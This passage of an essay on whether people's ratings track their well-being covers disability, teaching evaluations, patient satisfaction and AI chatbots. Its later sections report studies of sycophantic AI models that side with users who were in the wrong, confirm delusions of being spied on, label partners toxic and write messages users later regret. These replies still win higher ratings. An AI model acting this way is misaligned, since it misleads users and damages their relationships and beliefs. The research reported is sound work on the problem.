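Disabled people also tend to rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a compilation by the disability rights group Not Dead Yet, reports that 86% of people paralysed by a high spinal injury rated their quality of life as average or better.

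Patients in interviews like these may not have described their lives accurately. They might exaggerate how happy they are to please the people who look after them, or remember the good days better than the bad ones. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to avoid both problems by asking people at random moments how they felt. They studied 49 people with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week and had to keep to a strict diet. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education.

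For a week everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at a random moment in every 90-minute or two-hour period of the day. At each beep they rated their mood just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They gave about 40 ratings each. At the end of the week they estimated their mood in various circumstances, including life on dialysis. The table shows the averages.

| | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
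|---|---|---|
| Mood reported during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood remembered from that week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mood in a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Mood when imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Mood when imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The dialysis patients were in nearly as good a mood as the healthy people, and the 0.13-point difference could be due to chance. Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about 1.05 points, eight times the measured difference. They thought they would feel bad more than good, but the patients mostly felt good.

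The patients showed little sign of exaggerating. They remembered their week accurately, while the healthy people remembered theirs as worse than it was. This suggests that healthy people's gloomy outlook explains a small part of the usual gap between what patients report and what outsiders expect.

With only 49 pairs, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, though those who refused but filled in a short questionnaire rated their usual mood 0.74 on average, much like the participants. The study also necessarily left out people who had died or stopped treatment.

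Psychologists call this kind of adjustment hedonic adaptation, which Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, define as a reduction in how strongly good or bad circumstances affect people's feelings. The patients seem to have adapted without realising it. They thought they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy people actually reported. So they overrated good health, unlike Elster's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't have are sour.

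### Who is making the mistake?

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues, most fully in *The Minority Body* (2016), that when disabled people rate their lives higher than outsiders expect, it begs the question to say that they have adapted and that their ratings are therefore too high. People also adapt to parenthood and promotion, and we don't usually distrust them for it. We distrust a contented blind woman because we have already decided that blindness is bad for her, when her contentment was supposed to be evidence about whether it is.

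Barnes also thinks this reasoning would justify dismissing testimony we should accept. A gay man in a hostile town may be glad he is gay, though his life would be easier if he weren't. If we could dismiss a disabled person's testimony as adaptive, we could dismiss his too. In Barnes's view, being disabled makes a person different but doesn't by itself make them worse off, although other people's prejudice and a lack of ramps can make being disabled much harder.

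The dialysis study supports part of this argument, since outsiders badly misjudged how patients felt. But as Riis and colleagues point out, people care about meaning, achievement and identity as well as mood, and may fear illness because of what it would do to those. Conditions also differ, since a deaf woman may have lost nothing she needs for a good life, while a patient with kidney failure will die without dialysis.

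Barnes's argument could also be used against Sen. If outsiders can be wrong about blindness, perhaps they are wrong about poverty too, and Vasanti's neighbours were right not to worry about her. To resist this conclusion, we need a reason to question contentment in one case and trust it in another, and that reason can't just restate our prejudices.

The philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that we should question a person's preference if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if we think she would change it after reflecting on it in better conditions. The first condition gives us reason to question the preferences of a woman who is malnourished because she always eats last, but not those of a wheelchair user who is happy with his life, since people who use wheelchairs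 can flourish.

Even then, Khader doesn't assume that the woman thinks she deserves less food. She may be giving up meals so that her children can eat, or to keep the goodwill of a husband she can't afford to leave. She would then be making a sensible trade-off in terrible circumstances, and would eat more at once if it didn't deprive her children or anger her husband. Outsiders should find this out by talking to her, and they may learn that she needs more food in the house and that her attitudes don't need to change.

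Khader's account relies on an idea of basic flourishing, so desire theorists may reject it. But it requires fewer assumptions about what is good for people than a full objective list does. We can agree that malnutrition is bad for nearly everyone without agreeing on whether knowledge is good for a carpenter who has no interest in it.

### Three explanations of a high rating

Suppose a woman living in hardship rates her life 8 out of 10 when outsiders expected a 3. If she isn't just being polite, there are at least three explanations. Her life may have become good again, because she has new friends and skills and no longer minds what first upset her. She may use the scale differently, so that her 8 means what someone else would call a 5. Or she may have stopped expecting what she lacks and now judge her life by a very low standard. More than one of these can be true at once.

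People use rating scales differently because a survey makes them sum up how they are in one of a few answers. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* describes this as a set of thresholds along a hidden scale of true health. If two women both have a true health of 50 out of 100, but one calls anything above 40 "good" and the other calls nothing below 60 "good", they will give different answers. Random differences in thresholds average out, but if poor people have lower thresholds than rich people, a survey will make the two groups look more alike in health than they are. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* (2007) gives the example of Aboriginal Australians, who tend to report better health than their death rates suggest.

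Researchers can look for differences in how people use a rating scale with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that everyone in the survey rates on the same scale as themselves. A vignette might describe Meena, who has enough to eat and two close friends but can't read and walks an hour a day to fetch water. Suppose two women each rate their own lives at 7, but the first rates Meena's life at 4 and the second rates it at 8. The first woman thinks she is better off than Meena and the second thinks she is worse off, so their 7s don't mean the same thing.

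In a 2004 study, the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. The Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher, although only Mexico held competitive elections. When the researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the characters in the vignettes, the Mexican respondents ranked higher.

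Vignettes work only if people understand them in the same way and judge themselves by the standard they apply to the characters. The second condition may fail for the people Sen worries about. Vasanti might have said that a woman in a story deserved better from her husband while expecting nothing better from her own. Vignettes would then not reveal the problem. Or she might have thought that every wife had to put up with such treatment, and rated the woman's life as generously as her own. Vignettes would reveal this, but her loss of hope for women in general would look like an unusual way of using the scale.

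Riis and colleagues couldn't rule out that dialysis patients called a moment "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it only "slightly pleasant". They doubted it, because in their earlier work the gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings was larger, not smaller, on scales with clearly defined points. The gap also persisted on scales that people couldn't reinterpret in this way. The third explanation also fits the patients poorly, since they still placed a high value on the health they had lost. The most likely explanation is therefore that the patients' mood really did recover.

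To tell whether someone has stopped expecting what she lacks, a researcher can ask separately what she has, what she would choose if it were offered, and what she thinks she is likely to get. A woman who says she is satisfied with her schooling, but would enrol if a free class opened nearby, still wants more education but has stopped expecting it. Researchers can also observe what happens when people's options improve. If the third explanation is right, people should start to want more, and their ratings may even fall for a while as their lives get better. If they try the new options and turn them down, that suggests they were right to be content. Their later opinions aren't proof either way, because living with the new options may have changed what they want.

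All the main theories of well-being imply that comparing different people's ratings is misleading if they use the scale differently. The theories disagree more about the other two explanations.

| Theory | If her life has become good again | If she has stopped expecting what she lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Her high rating is right if she feels as good as she says | It is still right, if she really does feel good |
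| Desire theory | It is right if she is getting what she wants | It is right if she no longer wants what she lacks, but too high if she has only lost hope of getting it |
| Objective-list theory | It is right if she has friendship and other goods as well as a good mood | It is too high, because she still lacks important goods |
| Hybrid theory | It is right if what she enjoys is worthwhile | It is too high if she has little that is worthwhile to enjoy |

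Desire theorists can agree with Sen about some cases. He says that people who don't desire things beyond their means may still value those things but lack hope of getting them. The woman who would enrol in a free class still wants an education, so desire theories also imply that she is worse off without one.

The theories disagree about the woman who would turn the class down because she has truly lost interest. A desire theorist who counts only her actual desires has to say that her lack of schooling doesn't make her life worse. One who instead counts the desires she would have had with better opportunities has to say which opportunities, since a girl raised in a palace would want things that no one needs. An objective-list theorist can say that she is missing something good whatever she would have wanted, but then has to explain why her case differs from that of the contented carpenter.

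## Do ratings agree with measured health and learning?

Health and learning allow a fairly direct test of ratings because both can be measured without relying on people's opinions. A blood pressure reading doesn't depend on what the patient thinks of her health, which is how researchers could tell that Indian surveys missed a lot of high blood pressure. Exam scores are similar, since a student can love a course and still fail the exam. Knowledge is on many objective lists of what is good for people and health is on some, and people who reject such lists usually want both anyway. Researchers can therefore find out which teachers and doctors did people the most good, and then check whether they also got the highest ratings.

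Exam scores and survival rates measure only part of learning and health. But if ratings don't track even those parts, we have less reason to trust them about goods we can't measure.

### Random assignment to professors

At most universities, students choose their courses, so a professor whose students do well may just attract good students. The US Air Force Academy instead assigns students to professors at random in its compulsory courses. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the records of 10,534 students who attended the academy between 2000 and 2007. Everyone in introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and took the same exams. The professors split the marking by question, with one marking question 1 for the whole course and another marking question 2, so a lenient professor could do little to raise her own students' scores.

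The students then had to take more mathematics and engineering, even if they planned to major in the humanities. Carrell and West could therefore measure each calculus professor's effect twice, once from the students' results in calculus and once from their results in later courses that built on it.

Professors who ranked high for their effect on calculus results tended to rank low for their effect on later results. Students' ratings of how effectively their professors helped them learn had a correlation of 0.36 with the first effect and −0.31 with the second. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in the ratings.

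To see what these correlations mean, suppose we pick two professors at random and bet that the one with the higher ratings is the better teacher. If ratings and teaching quality both follow a bell curve, the chance of winning the bet is:

P(win) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Here r is the correlation, and the arcsine is in radians. We would win about 62% of the time if "better" means better calculus results, but only about 40%, which is worse than chance, if it means better results later. More ratings probably wouldn't help much, because Carrell and West had already averaged each professor's ratings over several years.

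The cause is uncertain. Professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught mostly what was on it, while senior professors may have covered more material and given students a deeper understanding. That would explain why students of senior professors did worse in calculus but better in later courses. When students rated their professors, they had a good idea of how they were doing in calculus but couldn't yet tell how they would do in later courses such as aeronautical engineering.

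Students of a professor who was one standard deviation better than average scored only about 0.05 standard deviations higher on either measure, a difference that perhaps no student could have noticed in class. In Carrell and West's main statistical model, the negative relationship between professors' effects on the two measures was too weak to distinguish from chance, although the negative relationship between ratings and later results was more reliable.

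Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, found the same pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to teachers at random. Teachers whose students did better in later courses tended to get worse ratings. The differences between teachers were easier to notice here, at least at the extremes. In a 2011 draft, they estimated that the best teachers' students later outperformed the worst teachers' students by about 0.43 standard deviations.

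Braga and colleagues suggest that students rate their experience of taking a course, including the effort it required. They support this with evidence that the weather affected the ratings, presumably because it changes how pleasant a class is but not how well anyone teaches. If they are right, the students, like the children who preferred the pastry cook, may have judged their own experience correctly. Pellizzari told a reporter, in a story carried by the radio station WUTC (2014), that course evaluations may encourage bad teaching.

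### Why older studies were more encouraging

Few universities assign students to classes at random, so most researchers have looked at courses that several instructors teach to separate classes with the same exam. They check whether the classes that gave higher ratings also got higher marks. In a 1981 meta-analysis, *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, Peter Cohen combined the results from 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43, which he took as strong support for using ratings to judge teachers.

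*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) traced much of this correlation to very small studies, some of which compared only five classes. A correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant with five classes, but only about 0.14 with 190. If journals favor significant results, the small studies that get published will tend to report very large correlations. One study of five classes reported a correlation of 0.92, while the largest study, with 190 classes, found 0.04.

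Uttl and colleagues then collected 97 studies of their own. The average correlation was 0.23, and it fell to about 0.12 when they corrected for the bias from small studies. In the 34 studies that accounted for students' ability or knowledge before the course, the correlation was close to zero after the same correction.

The table converts each correlation into the chance of winning the bet.

| Evidence | Correlation between ratings and learning | Chance that the higher-rated of two instructors is the better teacher |
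|---|---|---|
| Cohen's meta-analysis | 0.43 | 64% |
| Uttl and colleagues, all 97 studies | 0.23 | 57% |
| The same, corrected for small studies | 0.12 | 54% |
| Only studies that allowed for earlier ability or knowledge, corrected | −0.06 | 48% |
| Carrell and West, results in the same course | 0.36 | 62% |
| Carrell and West, results in later courses | −0.31 | 40% |

The Air Force students' ratings correlated positively with their results in the same course, which is hard to reconcile with the near-zero correlation in Uttl's better-controlled studies. This may be because Carrell and West averaged ratings over several years, which removes noise that would otherwise pull a correlation towards zero. All of these studies also compare instructors whom a university had already hired and kept. Students may be very bad at ranking competent teachers but still quickly recognize one who is unfit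 to teach.

### Feeling that you have learned

Students may rate a professor on his jokes or his marking. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) asked students directly how much they had learned and then tested them.

The experiment involved 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. For one class, half had a polished lecture in which the instructor explained and solved a set of problems. The other half got the same handouts and solutions, but had to attempt each problem in small groups before the instructor solved it. In the next class, on a new topic, the two halves swapped methods. After each class, students said how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", and then took a twelve-question test. The person who wrote the tests hadn't seen the teaching materials,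 and the instructors hadn't seen the tests.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A student in the middle of the lecture group would have moved up to about the 68th percentile in test scores and down to about the 29th in how much she thought she had learned.

In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 said the active classes seemed disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 described frustration and confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took their struggle as a sign that they weren't learning, and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they were. Students who thought the instructor was effective, by which they mostly meant clear and well organised, felt they had learned more. Once the researchers controlled for these views of the instructor, the type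 of class made no difference to how much students felt they had learned.

All but one of the students interviewed found the lecture more enjoyable, so a hedonist could say that the hour was better for them. But the students also believed they had learned more from the lecture, when in fact they had learned less.

Students don't always dislike active classes. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, repeated the experiment with 146 medical students and nearly the same questions. These students scored higher after the active session and also felt they had learned more. The table shows how much the active class changed each measure, in standard deviations. I calculated the last row from the paper's figures for the other half and for the difference between the halves.

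| Students | Change in test score | Change in feeling of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics students | +0.46 | −0.56 |
| All medical students | +0.27 | +0.56 |
| Medical students with higher earlier grades | +0.05 | +0.48 |
| Medical students with lower earlier grades | +0.48 | +0.64 |

The medical students may have found their active session less of a struggle than the Harvard students did, who had to work through problems they didn't know how to solve. The medical students discussed each multiple-choice question for only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, and they had already done some team-based learning in their first year.

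For the medical students as a whole, how much they felt they had learned and their test scores moved in the same direction. But the half with higher grades gained almost nothing on the test and still felt that they had learned much more. It seems that both halves enjoyed the active session and inferred that it was teaching them, which was true only for the half with lower grades.

Other studies fall in between. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) compared two versions of a statistics workshop. Students who took part in an experiment and analysed their own data knew more afterwards than students who analysed ready-made data, but they didn't rate the workshop any higher. Only 39 students answered the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. In a larger survey, *Instructor facilitation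 mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it.

### Practising mathematics with AI

AI assistants can make studying feel easier. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how such assistants affect learning in an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam without help. One group practised with only their books and notes. A second group could use a chatbot based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, which would give them the answer if they asked. A third group used a version of this chatbot that teachers had helped to design, which gave hints and withheld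 the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | That they had learned no less than the others |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same | That they had done better on the exam |

Both groups with a chatbot overestimated how much they had learned. Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer, so they got through the problems without practising the skill the exam tested. They had seen themselves get many problems right but had no comparable evidence of what they couldn't do alone.

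The hints prevented most of the harm to learning but didn't correct the students' beliefs. If the school had chosen between the chatbots and the books by asking students how much they had learned, it wouldn't have found out that the ordinary chatbot harmed learning. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, and a better tutor might well raise exam scores too, but these models can also do more of a student's homework.

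### Do satisfied patients live longer?

American health plans use patient surveys to evaluate doctors and sometimes to set their pay. In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton, Jerant and colleagues studied 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. They answered four questions about how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated all their health care from 0 to 10.

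Fenton and colleagues checked death records for 36,428 of these people, 1,396 of whom died over the next few years. After adjusting for age, income, illness and many other factors, the most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (the plausible range was 5% to 53%). The most satisfied patients also spent about 9% more on health care in the year after the survey and were more likely to be admitted to hospital.

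Perhaps doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. Fenton and colleagues cite evidence that doctors order more scans for back pain when their pay depends more on patient satisfaction.

But nobody assigned these patients to doctors at random. Very sick people may depend on their doctors more, feel more grateful to them, and die sooner because of their illness. When Fenton and colleagues left out the sickest patients, however, the extra risk of death rose to 44%, which counts against this explanation. *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the journal by Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), gave several methodological reasons why the result might be spurious.

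Some of the same researchers returned to the question with more data. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) studied 92,952 people, of whom 907 died within the two years of the survey. When the researchers adjusted only for factors such as age, sex and income, the most satisfied patients were no more likely to die than the least satisfied. After they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying than the least satisfied. Further adjustments for smoking, chronic disease and use of health care barely changed this.

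So the result depends on self-rated health, which is itself a rating, and this could create a false link between satisfaction and death. Suppose 1,000 patients rate everything generously and 1,000 rate everything strictly. In each group, 200 people are seriously ill, of whom 4% die, and 800 are well, of whom 1% die. Each group has 16 deaths, so satisfaction makes no difference. But half of the ill people in the generous group describe their health as good, while none in the strict group do. If a researcher compares only people who say their health is good, she will find 12 deaths among 900 generous raters (1.3%) and 8 among 800 strict ones (1%). Satisfied patients will seem a third more likely to die.

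The data also fit a more worrying explanation, in which satisfied patients really were as healthy as they claimed, but something cancelled out the lower death rate they should have had. Jerant also found that the link held only for women, which neither explanation accounts for.

A 2013 review of 55 studies by Cathal Doyle, Laura Lennox and Derek Bell is more favourable to ratings. It found that a better patient experience usually went with safer and more effective care. Patients who reported better experiences tended to have better health, both by their own account and on objective measures. They were also more likely to take their medicines as advised and to go for screening and vaccinations.

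Some of this agreement probably arises because good communication improves health. A patient is more likely to take a pill if her doctor explains why she needs it, so her rating of the explanation is evidence of something that helps her. Some of the agreement may also arise because people who have recovered tend to think well of the hospital. Fenton and Jerant partly avoided this problem by measuring satisfaction before they counted deaths.

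The wording of the questions could also matter. "Did anyone tell you which side effects to look out for?" is about something that affects a patient's safety, while a patient rating her satisfaction with a hospital stay might consider the food and the parking. This can't be the whole explanation, because four of Fenton's five questions were also about what doctors had done. But those four were about the doctors' manner, and a doctor who listens carefully and explains everything clearly can still prescribe the wrong drug.

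On that last point, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In their review, Doyle and colleagues found only limited evidence that patients' ratings agree with the technical quality of their care, and Fenton and colleagues cite a study of frail older patients that found no relationship. The link with mortality is too fragile to show that pleasing patients shortens their lives. The review gives better grounds for trusting patients about how well their doctors communicate than about whether the treatment was right.

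### When do ratings track the good?

Ratings agreed best with results that people could already see. The Air Force students' ratings agreed with their results in the course they were taking but not in later ones. In Cohen's meta-analysis, ratings agreed more closely with learning when students knew their final grades before rating their professors. That may be because they had a better idea of how much they had learned, or because they were rewarding professors for good grades.

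A quick result doesn't help people rate accurately if they can't see it. The Harvard students took their test minutes after rating the class, but they gave their ratings before anyone had shown them what they could and couldn't do.

Raters should also judge better if they have tried the alternative, as Mill thought, but that may not be enough. An Air Force student takes introductory calculus with one professor and never finds out how she would have done with another. The Harvard students did try both kinds of class, one after the other, and still preferred the one that taught them less. Students who already knew more physics were better at judging how much they had learned, so raters may also need to know what a good result looks like. More time might help as well. In a later Harvard course that used active classes all semester, over 65% of students said they had come to think better of the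 method, though the instructor had also explained the research to them near the start.

Ratings are most likely to be too low when something beneficial feels unpleasant or unproductive. Students often reread a chapter when they would learn more by quizzing themselves on it. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (2019) attributes this partly to the mistake the Harvard students made, of taking effort as a sign that they weren't learning. Fenton and colleagues point out that doctors often have to raise subjects that disturb patients, such as drug use or the risks of a test they have asked for. Patients may give doctors lower ratings for raising these subjects, even though doing so is part of a doctor's job.

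People can also overestimate how much they gained, and this error is harder to notice. The medical students with higher grades and the Turkish students with the hint-giving chatbot both made it, even though they had no unpleasant experience to mislead them.

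## Do people approve of AI responses that are bad for them?

An exam showed that the Turkish students had learned less from their chatbots than they believed. But people also ask AI systems whether to apologise to a sister, leave a boyfriend or change careers, and no exam can show whether that advice is good. To find out whether people approve of bad advice on these questions, researchers need another way to tell that it was bad. They have looked at whether people try to make up after a quarrel, how much thought they give to a problem, whether they come to believe false things, and how they feel a few weeks later.

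These signs point to different kinds of harm. A woman who wrongly comes to believe that her neighbours are spying on her has lost some knowledge, which is good for her according to many objective-list theories, even if she is pleased with her conclusion. A man who sends his brother a harsh message and regrets it has acted against his own aims. For a hedonist, whether either was harmed depends on how they felt, which most of the studies didn't measure.

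### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Sycophancy is an AI system's agreement or praise that the facts do not warrant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided they were. Eleven AI models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases on average. Across all 11,587 prompts in the study, the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Some prompts described lying about having sent documents or copying a supervisor's signature onto new work.

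Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four quarrels from the forum, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel from their past over eight turns with an AI model that either took their side or didn't. The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

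| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

So people gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make up with the other person. In their messages to that person, 50% of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received a critical one.

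In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought better of the adviser if they believed it was human, but sycophancy changed their view of the quarrel about equally in both groups.

Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they don't seem to have knowingly preferred comfort to honesty. If they thought they were getting a neutral opinion, their approval rested on a false belief, which makes it poor evidence that the replies were good for them.

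The experiments have two weaknesses. First, they compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference arose because flattery made people stubborn and how much because criticism made them apologetic. Second, in the experiment with real quarrels, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. Some participants may have owed no apology, in which case the sycophantic model happened to give them the right answer.

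Failing to apologise also isn't obviously bad for the person who fails to do it. Her friend may deserve an apology even if giving it has some disadvantage for her. She is more likely to be harmed by losing the friend. Most people who ask for advice about a friend presumably want to keep the friendship, so a desire theorist could agree with an objective-list theorist that losing it would be bad for her. However, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, so we don't know how many friendships suffered.

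### The chatbot people like and the one that makes them think

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them. The experiment did not cast them as the one in the wrong. Each person discussed the problem with one of three chatbots: one that validated the person's view, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with no special instructions.

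People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The popular chatbot's effects were similar to the validating one's, which suggests that chatbots were still agreeable by default in 2026.

The Harvard physics students showed that people can misjudge how much they have learned. But a researcher can observe longer and more thoughtful replies, and these point the same way. The validating chatbot didn't make anyone less happy, at least during the conversation, but its users missed out on a better understanding of their own situation, which is an objective good. Whether it also set back their aims depends on why they used it. Someone who wanted comfort got it, but someone who wanted to decide whether to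 call her ex-boyfriend got less help than she could have had.

People may still prefer a sycophantic AI when they can compare it with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

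This is closer to Mill's test than most ratings, since the judges had tried every option. But they had tried only three short chats, and the harm may take longer to appear. Other experiments in the same paper found that sycophantic AI makes talking to other people feel harder and less satisfying over time, which a person choosing on the first day can't have taken into account.

People may also fail to notice sycophancy when it hurts their work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, to fix problems in machine-learning models, and rated them about equally helpful and reliable. One participant had a mistaken theory about what was wrong with a model. The less sycophantic chatbot contradicted him, and he marked it down as unreliable because he still believed his theory. Another did worse with the sycophantic chatbot and blamed his own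 questions. Sycophancy hurt these people's own aim of solving the problem, so even a pure desire theorist would say that the ratings were wrong. The ratings were still of some use, since participants noticed that the less sycophantic chatbot offered more alternative ideas and felt they had improved more with it.

The chatbot responses people prefer can be worse for society without being worse for the people themselves. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,982 people rated conversations about politics with a chatbot that represented their own side or the other side. They were most satisfied when a chatbot from their own side agreed with them. The conversations that reduced polarisation were those in which an ally disagreed or an opponent agreed, and people found both less satisfying. Less polarisation is probably good for a country, but it is much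 less clear that it makes a particular voter's life go better, so her low rating may be an accurate measure of how good the conversation was for her. The lower satisfaction with opponents who agreed also shows that people's ratings depend on who is agreeing with them, not just on whether the chatbot agrees.

Agreeable chatbots may have some benefits. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. In about 9% of the discussions, users raised serious concerns, such as that it validated harmful thoughts. Others valued the support, and some compared it to accepted methods in psychotherapy. One user was worried by an article about a woman going through a divorce who had found ChatGPT helpful although it only flattered her. A hedonist might see no problem if she felt better and continued to feel better.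 An objective-list theorist would also ask whether she now understood her marriage. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubt that the case against sycophancy is complete, and are testing whether developers should adjust the level of sycophancy for different people.

### What people rate highly in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that ordinary consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, between 12 and 19 December 2025. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers choose the chatbot and often the topic. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers had versions of Claude classify the conversations to protect users' privacy. On a test set that people had also labelled, over 95% of the AI's labels were within one step of the human label on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

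Sharma and colleagues were looking for disempowerment. They define a situation as disempowering to the extent that a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition combines two ideas about what is good for people. Inaccurate beliefs count as bad for her whether or not she minds them, as they would on an objective list. The other two conditions depend on her own values, which Sharma and colleagues think each person has to discover for herself.

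A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the researchers mostly counted conversations that could distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. In some, Claude agreed with users who believed they were being stalked or spied on, using words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

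To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the thumbs-up rate for conversations of this kind with the rate for the whole sample.

| What the AI might distort | Example of a severe case | Approval where there was a moderate or severe risk | Approval where the distortion seems to have happened |
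|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's view of right and wrong | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Above average | Well below average |

Approval was above average for all three kinds of risk, and the pattern was similar across subjects. So it can't be just that people who ask about relationships rate more generously than people who ask about software. But people who confide in an AI may be more grateful than others who ask about the same subject. A thumbs-up in this sample also applied to the whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response.

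The low approval in the last column is less encouraging than it looks. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so high approval would have been strange. Some users, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". They knew they had acted against their own aims, and their ratings reflected it. A person who regretted a message but never mentioned it to Claude wouldn't have appeared in this group.

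Distorted beliefs are harder to detect from ratings. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted conspiracy theories and then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them still believed the theory, and approval of such conversations stayed above average. These users are like the deceived wife who gives her marriage top marks. A rating made in hindsight would reveal the regretted message, but it would reveal the conspiracy theory only if the user had since learned that it was false.

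Some risky conversations harmed no one. A man who finds it hard to write to his father may be glad to let an AI do it, and the letter may express exactly what he feels. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI isn't bad in itself, and that the high approval might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. If it does, a desire theorist has less reason to object to the ratings for value judgements and actions. The conspiracy theories remain a problem, since few people want false beliefs about whether they are being followed.

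### Approval after a month

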